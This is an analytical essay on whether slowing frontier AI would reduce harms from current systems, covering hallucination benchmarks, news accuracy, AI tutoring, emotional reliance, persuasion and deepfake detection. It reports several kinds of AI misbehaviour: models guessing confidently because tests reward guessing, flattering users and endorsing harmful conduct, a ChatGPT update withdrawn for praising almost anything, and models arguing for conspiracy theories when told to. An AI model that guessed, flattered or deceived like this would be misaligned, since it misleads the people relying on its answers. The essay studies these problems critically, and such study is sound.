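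The example is incomplete. Harm per question fell from £1 to 75p, and the extra two million questions presumably brought many good answers. If those people would otherwise have asked a worse source, such as a website selling supplements, the total harm from bad medical advice may have fallen even though the chatbot's share of it rose. Judging whether AI leaves people worse off requires comparing it with the sources they would otherwise use, and very few studies do this.

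Something like the invented example may have happened in American courts, where lawyers who draft with chatbots sometimes cite judgments that do not exist. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 for 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The count is second-hand, and part of the rise must come from judges and opposing lawyers learning to check for fabrications. Still, the problem persisted even though models improved a lot that year.

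### Why models guess

Many of these errors are hallucinations, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text like the text in an enormous collection. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears in the collection once or not at all, the model has no way to work it out, but it can still produce a plausible date because it has learned what birthdays look like. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

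They also prove a lower limit on such errors. To produce only valid statements, a model must in effect tell valid statements from plausible false ones. The rate at which it produces errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in a test where half are valid and half are errors. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

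The second stage is post-training, in which developers shape how the finished base model behaves. They could use it to teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that knows just as much but admits uncertainty. Of ten popular tests that the researchers checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. The people who rate answers during training may add to the problem, since they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

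Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to include the penalty for wrong answers in the question. For example, the instructions might be to answer only if more than 90% confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus nine for a wrong one. A model that is 80% confident would have an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 from answering, so it would do better to abstain.

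Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and blaming the tests is a little convenient for a developer, since developers choose what they train for. But the argument about incentives is sound, and it implies that capability solves only part of the problem. A model that has learned more facts will face fewer questions it cannot answer, but how it handles the rest depends on how its makers reward it.

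*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof is compatible with very low error rates, such as one wrong answer in a billion. The same paper cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which developers can train on.

### Knowing more and guessing less

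Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their makers, runs a benchmark that separates knowledge from guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, each hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answer. The model cannot search the web and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another AI model grades the answers as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

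*Accuracy* is the share of all questions a model gets right. The *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, although it gave wrong answers to only 20% of the questions. People easily misread the rate as the chance that any given answer is false.

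In the autumn of 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate, although only one model beat it on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The following figures for four other models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Those marked "about" are calculated from the firm's published scores.

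| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | about 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Fable 5.2 gets far more questions right than Argon but also gives about six times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so someone checking a drug dose may need a different model from someone brainstorming for a pub quiz. Artificial Analysis subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which gives Fable a score of 67 and Argon 46. With the nine-point penalty from Kalai and colleagues' example, Fable would score about −29 and Argon about +29, though Fable might well guess less if it were told about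 the penalty.

The benchmark shows that capability and restraint in guessing are separate properties. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a hallucination rate of 8%, a low rate that broad knowledge can't explain and that almost no frontier model matches. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer correctly, but this rises to 11% at high effort. The rates of OpenAI's models have moved in both directions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose four points. On the revised test, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra.

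Restraint can also reduce the number of correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows that Argon guessed much less than other leading models on the older test, but its share of correct answers was five points lower than that of Google's previous large model. Argon may have declined some questions it would have got right.

Capability still matters. In November 2025 the best overall performer, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. A year later, after the firm had removed the easiest questions, Fable 5.2 got 79% right and about 12% wrong. The newer model is much less likely to give a false answer to a hard question, even though it often guesses when it does not know. This is the best evidence for the view that holding capability back would keep people exposed to avoidable errors.

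Developers' own figures also show improvement but are hard to compare. OpenAI uses a different hallucination measure, and its published rates have changed. Fortune found from archived copies of OpenAI's September launch announcement that the company first gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. The figure for its predecessor changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of the model people could use. Both versions show a large improvement, but revisions this large make the figures not much use for estimating harm.

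### Answers about the news

The benchmark uses hard questions and no web search, so its results are weak evidence of how often people get bad answers in ordinary use. The largest study that tries to measure this in everyday products is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which covers news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked on it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In June and July 2025, their journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged each answer's accuracy and sourcing, and whether it separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

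They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common, in 31%, was a missing or misleading source, or a claim credited to a broadcaster that had not reported it. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. In one case, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that 81% of the answers had a problem if minor ones are included.

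Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. The Sofia Globe reported that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. Most of these were sourcing problems, which affected 72% of Gemini's answers and less than 25% of each of the others'. Google's models now guess less than almost any others on the Artificial Analysis test, probably both because Google has improved them a great deal and because the two tests measure quite different things. Whether an answer links to the right article depends on both the model and how the company connects it to search results.

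An answer can also have a "significant problem" without causing much harm. A reader who learns something true but attributed to the wrong newspaper loses very little, though the newspaper may lose a visitor. The 20% of answers with major accuracy problems is a better starting point for estimating harm, but the study did not track what readers believed or did afterwards.

Readers do not seem to check AI answers much. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In separate research that the BBC published alongside the study, just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to summarise the news accurately.

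The assistants had been getting better. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the second round was 37%, a fall of more than a quarter. But use has also grown. The Reuters Institute's yearly survey found that 7% of people used chatbots for news in 2025 and 10% in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Multiplying the two changes together leaves the number of answers with significant problems almost unchanged. This is only an illustration, because the periods do not match and nobody knows whether each user asks more questions than before.

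The EBU does not seem to have run a later round of the research. It said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that it was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures describe assistants from the middle of 2025, so they don't measure how current ones perform.

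### Good answers that do not help

The discussion so far has covered only bad outcomes that come from bad answers. A model can also answer well and still leave its user no better off, or worse off.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 British adults short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in less than 35%, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not pick the right suggestion from the several they received. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, but a higher score on a medical exam would not by itself have closed the gap between the chatbots' results and those of their users.

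Education has better evidence, because researchers can assign some pupils to an AI tutor at random and test everyone afterwards.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used Gemini in half of their lessons. They set the aims and wrote starting questions, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, and Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm set and ran the exams. Pupils who started out stronger gained more. Google and Fab AI write that more accurate or more personalised AI will not automatically bring bigger gains for those who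 start behind.

In the Gemini classes, 69% of pupils used the tutor for at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, whereas voluntary take-up of new tools and programmes often stays around 5%, according to Google and Fab AI. They describe the intervention as an integrated approach rather than a technological fix, and think the teachers were as essential to the pupils' progress as Gemini was.

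They may be right, but the trial tested teacher-led lessons and Gemini as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. An earlier experiment compared two chatbots that ran on the same model, so it gives clearer evidence that the way a tutor works can determine whether it helps. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, the same chatbot instructed to give hints instead of answers, or no chatbot. Both chatbots greatly improved students' work in practice sessions. In a later exam without help, students who had used the standard chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had one, while students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those without a chatbot.

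The standard chatbot harmed its users largely by doing the exercises for them. GPT-4 made many mistakes in that study, but a model that made none would have made it even easier for users to avoid practising.

### Emotional reliance

Chatbots are also available at any hour, patient and usually agreeable, and some people come to depend on them for comfort or company. In the best-known figures, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that comes to roughly 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third.

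Those numbers cover people who use ChatGPT while in distress, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users. Some of them will have been helped by having something to talk to.

The experiments are short and their results are mixed. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least over a week. No experiment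 has run long enough to show the effects of several years of use.

The evidence about flattery, which probably encourages dependence, is firmer. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. Training models on users' approval will therefore tend to produce flattery, much as training them on tests that reward guessing produces guesses.

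In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that was based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model praised almost anything. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5, but so many users who had grown attached to the old model protested that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

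The most serious allegations are in lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with one of its characters. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he bypassed its safeguards. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some over suicides and some over delusions.

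A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, and a complaint gives only one side's account. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote to a desperate teenager, and some of the published extracts are appalling, but they can't show what he would have done without it. A list of cases also can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. At average world rates, about 70,000 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide every year even if none of them used a chatbot, and nobody knows how often a chatbot has contributed to a suicide or helped prevent one.

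Developers can change what their models write without building more capable ones. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 raised the share of acceptable answers from 77% to 91% in difficult conversations about self-harm, and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance. The improvement came from further post-training of a model already on the market. OpenAI wrote both the test and the standard, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Character.AI went further and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

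### Which failures better models cure

More capable models are most clearly better where older ones lacked knowledge or reasoned badly. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, trained to work through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted one. Errors of this kind have become much rarer in a short time, and a slowdown would probably keep models that make more of them in use for longer.

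Guessing and flattery depend more on what developers reward. Better models make it easier for developers to reduce both, but these problems can still get worse as capability improves, as guessing did in OpenAI's last two releases. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra. He found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, a weakness he had thought models no longer had.

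Better models help least with unchecked citations, copied homework and lonely people's dependence on AI. They may make some of these problems worse, because people rely more on a tool that is usually right and pleasant to use. The remedies that have worked so far are mostly changes in how people deploy these systems, such as having an AI tutor give hints or having a teacher plan the lesson around the tutor. Schools and companies can make those changes with the models they already have.

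## Do more capable systems help deceivers more than their targets?

When a propagandist asks a chatbot for a convincing case for something untrue and gets one, the harm comes from AI doing what its user asked, so better AI could make it worse. But the people he hopes to fool can also use better AI to check his claims, recognise his fakes or argue back. Whether a slowdown would protect them depends on which side gains more from each improvement, and the answer differs between arguments, pictures and voices.

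### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The central evidence on arguments comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, on 707 issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. The issues were ordinary policy questions, so the experiments measured persuasion, which a deceiver needs, and not deception itself.

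Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. The increase was similar, at 1.8 points, among open-weight models that the researchers had post-trained identically. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own undisclosed ways, it was only 0.3 points, and the uncertainty range included zero.

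Post-training mattered more than scale. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. The study's trend line predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in scale. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

The researchers then tried to make a small model persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked one. Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or slightly exceeding that of the August version of GPT-4o.

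This is a little less alarming than it sounds, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o. Anyone copying the method in early 2025 would have needed the laptop, access to a leading company's model, and tens of thousands of recorded conversations. The need for a leading company's model has mostly gone, now that open-weight models match the GPT-4 of 2023.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Tailoring may matter more in stories. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people use AI to help write stories about their own lives after a satellite cyberattack or a cut in science funding. Writing the satellite story moved policy attitudes by half a standard deviation more than reading an expert's story did. The difference was less than a third as large for science funding.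 Writing a story differs from reading one in several ways, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the personal details contributed.

Packing conversations with facts worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. But many of the claims were wrong. An automated checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate, but for the March version of GPT-4o it rated only 62% accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points worse than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

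The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. Models that make a great many claims seem to make more false ones, and their listeners respond to the number of claims.

### Would a limit on scale help?

On these estimates, a government that stopped models from growing would prevent a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase it blocked. The methods that produce larger gains would remain available, since anyone can write a better prompt and anyone with a downloaded model can train it further. The restriction would also disadvantage the targets, because larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with identical post-training.

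A limit on capability is broader than a limit on scale because post-training also changes what a model can do. So a rule that required companies to test new models for persuasiveness might have caught the March version of GPT-4o, but it wouldn't catch a propagandist who tunes an open-weight model at home.

Experiments with later models mostly support this inference. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models up to and including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and a group of professional canvassers by 5.9. The AI still won after the researchers coached the debaters with a tool that showed what it would have said in their place. It lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write at a human length and pace, about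 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

So the advantage over experts came largely from speed, which ordinary chatbots have had for years and would keep if frontier development slowed.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models from 2025 on more than 19,000 people. A conversation with a model raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study in a similar setting used the older Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to recent gains in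 general capability. If they are right, pacing would somewhat limit AI persuasion. But models of the same generation also differed a lot. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved about 19% of people and Grok 4 about 12%, which suggests that each company's training choices still matter a great deal.

Chen and colleagues used the same instruction as the 2025 study but also failed to replicate the overall benefit of facts. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. The number of claims may therefore be a less general explanation than it first appeared. It also seems to explain changes in opinion better than changes in action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 points, but the approaches that changed the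 most minds did not win the most signatures.

All these participants were paid to talk, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. A campaign that can't get 15 minutes of a voter's attention, whether months before the vote or on the eve of it, will achieve much less than the experiments suggest.

The fading of persuasion over time protects voters better than it protects fraud victims, because a swindler needs only one payment. The same researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI raised it by 21p. The charity was real, but nothing in the result suggests the AI would have raised less for a fake one.

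### Arguing people out of false beliefs

Persuasion can also weaken false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed conspiracy theories discuss those theories with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Few earlier methods had worked nearly as well.

Old conspiracy theories have well-known rebuttals, so Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested new ones. They ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both, discussing the theories with a language model lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with chatting about something unrelated. It lowered belief by about 6 points compared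 with reading a list of the known facts. People who had these discussions in the first experiment were later less inclined to suspect a hidden truth behind a second attempt on Trump, but those in the second experiment were as suspicious as others about a later attack on a church.

The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, according to Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version, with its safeguards in place, had nearly identical effects.

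Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, were at least as effective in both directions, shifting belief by 16 to 25 points towards whichever side the researchers had assigned. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory in only about a fifth of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. All four were among the most capable models of their time, which suggests that their developers' decisions explain the difference.

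Adding one instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories from about 12 points to 4.6, but hardly changed its ability to debunk them. The remaining effect came partly from true facts arranged to mislead, which a fact-checker can't easily correct.

Costello and colleagues found some other advantages for the truth. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Debunking was more than twice as likely as promoting the theory to move someone by 40 points or more. After debunking, far fewer people were willing to post in favour of the theory, while promoting it had little effect on what they would post. However, the correction came immediately, and most victims of a real propagandist won't get one. People also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than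 the debunking model's.

Neither side can do much to persuade people who don't want to talk. Defenders have an advantage here that the experiments don't measure, because hundreds of millions of people already consult mainstream assistants, while a propagandist has to attract people to his own. This only helps if the companies behind those assistants want the assistants to be truthful, since a company that wanted to mislead its users would be well placed to do it.

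People are bad at noticing false claims during a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Machines do much better. The automated checker in the 2025 experiments gave scores that correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84), and it checked 466,769 claims, which no human team would have done.

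Very new claims are harder to check because nobody has yet published the facts. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims and tested a briefing about them. GPT-4o-mini judged claims about events after its training, with and without the briefing. On a seven-point scale, it rated true claims 0.77 points more believable than AI-written false ones without the briefing, and 2.06 points more believable with it. Among 749 people, the same briefing produced no significant improvement overall, though it helped with unfamiliar topics and didn't make them doubt true claims.

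### Can people still recognise a fake?

The share of fakes that people catch means little unless you also know how often they call real things fake, because someone who called everything fake would catch every fake.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, could tell real from fake in silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. The fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The volunteers identified 52.6% of the fakes, which the researchers describe as barely above chance. But the volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

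The volunteers could not tell one generator's clips from real footage. That generator, LTX 2.3, can animate a single real frame, and anyone can download it. The volunteers called 25% of these clips fake, almost the same share as for real footage.

*Synthetic Realities* (2026), a test with 87 participants, found that clips made from a still image were the easiest to recognise, the opposite of the *DF26* result. The two studies used different generators and subjects, so it is unsafe to generalise about which method fools people. For photographs, *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes earlier tests with results from about 48% to 76%, the highest from a very large sample.

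| What people judged | Fakes they caught | Real items they called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Video from seven recent generators (Shykula and colleagues) | 53% | 24% |
| LTX 2.3 clips that start from a real frame (Shykula and colleagues) | 25% | 24% |
| Video made from a text description (*Synthetic Realities*) | 43% | 36% |
| Video made from a still image (*Synthetic Realities*) | 79% | 36% |
| Photographs, in an earlier test of 50,444 people (*What you see is not what you get anymore*) | 76% | 26% |

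The generators that make the best video did not make the fakes that fooled people most often. LTX 2.3 ranks below the four commercial systems in *DF26* on a public leaderboard of video quality, yet the volunteers caught about three-quarters of the fakes from two of those systems, Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6. Each of these figures rests on only 100 or so answers, and the commercial clips covered fewer kinds of scene. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that holding back the leading companies would keep convincing fakes out of circulation.

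Practice and talent help a little. In one of the earlier tests, showing people typical flaws raised their accuracy on faces from 48% to 59%. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that people with exceptional memories for faces were better at spotting synthetic ones. Both tests used older fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), whose full title adds "for now", looks at a Reddit forum where people examine suspect items together.

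Cloned voices are harder to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the typical listener accepted a clone as the real speaker 83% of the time, but rarely confused two different people who sounded alike. Listeners were harder to fool in *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026), where they judged the clone and the real speaker to be different people in 41% of responses. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested strangers' voices and notes that people know the voices of partners and close friends very well. A clone might therefore fool a bank more easily than a husband, though a husband may be easier to fool when he gets a terrified call at three in the morning than he would be in a laboratory.

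Once people can't tell a five-second clip from a real one, making it more realistic doesn't help the deceiver. But fakes can still get longer, match sound to picture better, and become better at holding a live conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone. Further progress would remove that weakness, which matters most for fake video calls like the one in the Arup fraud.

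### Detectors, watermarks and labels

Software can look for traces that people miss, but it tends to recognise only the kinds of fakes it was trained on. Loth and colleagues describe a detector with almost 99% accuracy on tests such as FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. Shykula and colleagues tested nine leading detectors, all trained on that collection, on modern video. They scored each detector by the chance that it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is guesswork. One detector fell from 94% on a set of face fakes to 50% on the new clips. The best detector scored 70% on the new clips. When set so that its two error rates were equal, it missed 36% of the fakes and flagged 36% of the real clips as fake.

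Even a far better detector would raise many false alarms on a social network where most videos are real. Suppose one video in a hundred is a deepfake, and a detector catches 95% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos. Out of 10,000 videos, it would flag 95 deepfakes and 495 real videos, so about five out of six flagged videos would be real.

Retraining a detector on newer fakes can help a lot, depending on which fakes are used. The researchers retrained the best detector on fake official statements made with one open generator. Its score rose from 77% to 96% on Google's Veo 3.1 and from 67% to 97% on Grok Imagine, although it had not been trained on clips from either. Its score on Kling 3.0 did not improve, and retraining on LTX clips slightly lowered the average. The service that supplied the commercial clips also prohibited training on them. Defenders could do better if companies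 gave them samples from each new generator before releasing it.

Another approach is to mark content when it is made. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content itself. A *provenance record* is a signed note attached to the file that lists where the file came from and how it was edited. The main standard for these records is C2PA, which Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft helped create, and some cameras and image generators now support it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), its main limits are that using it is voluntary and that taking a screenshot or uploading the file to most sites removes the record. A missing record therefore proves nothing about the content. As Loth and colleagues note, a valid record shows who signed the file but not whether the content is true.

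Since August 2026, the EU has required companies to build machine-readable marks into the content their AI generators produce. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with the standard marks intact. The platforms labelled only 61% of it and commonly stripped the marks after upload. The platforms had also labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive subjects. The typical deepfake in this group had 160,000 views.

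That may still be progress. An earlier audit by the publication Indicator, which tested fewer generators, found automatic labels on about half of the test uploads to YouTube, a third of those to TikTok and 14% of those to Instagram. But Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling only some items made people more likely to believe misleading items without labels.

A platform that discards the marks it receives could keep them without a better model, and regulators could require this however fast AI develops. But such a rule wouldn't bind someone who runs an open-weight generator and leaves the marks out.

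### Who gains from further progress?

In open argument, capability alone favours neither side. Claude, Gemini and Grok could all both spread and debunk conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can remove most of a model's ability to spread them while keeping its ability to debunk them. More capable models would help defenders if companies make that choice, because a model can stick to the truth only if it can identify it. They would help attackers if companies don't, or if attackers run their own models.

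Attackers already have most of what they need to fake photographs, short video clips and recorded voices. Further progress would do little to help them fool people who aren't using detection tools, and it could help defenders build better detectors. It therefore probably favours defenders slightly, though they start at a disadvantage. A slowdown wouldn't remove the generators people have already downloaded.

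AI helps deceivers and their targets more evenly when the scam is a written message. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to 101 people. Emails written entirely by AI got 54% of their recipients to click a link, the same share as emails written by human experts. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected about 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Better models should improve both scam messages and the filters that catch them. Filters are most effective in email, where providers scan messages before anyone reads them. Dating apps and encrypted chats often have no filter, so attackers gain more there.

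More capable systems most clearly help attackers when the deception is live or automated. A fake colleague who can answer questions on a video call defeats the checks people normally rely on, and the best defence, hanging up and ringing back on a known number, does not depend on AI. Loth and colleagues describe systems of AI agents that could plan a campaign, invent its characters and adjust the messages according to how people respond. Computing power, rather than human labour, would then limit the campaign's size. Such campaigns need models that stay coherent over long tasks, a frontier ability that has improved quickly. Pacing could therefore plausibly delay these attackers, at least until open-weight models caught up.

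## What would a slowdown do to the harms of systems already in use?

Stopping work on new models does not withdraw the ones already in use. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the availability of the current Claude models. People will keep using them over the winter, and the models will keep making the same kinds of mistakes.

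A slowdown would reduce the everyday harm from existing systems in some ways and add to it in others. Companies would have computing power free for other uses, and everyone else would have more time before the next model arrived.

### Computing power moves to customers

AI companies train models on much the same chips they use for inference (running finished models for users). A company barred from training new models will want another use for its chips, and the obvious one is selling more of its existing service.

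Some proposals would make this compulsory. The best known are in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a small group of AI forecasters, published in August 2026, about a week after the employees' letter on pacing. The simplest option it proposes is a pause, which the government would enforce by making companies use all their computing power for inference for outside customers. Any chip not serving a customer would have to sit idle. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government can put subtler rules in place.

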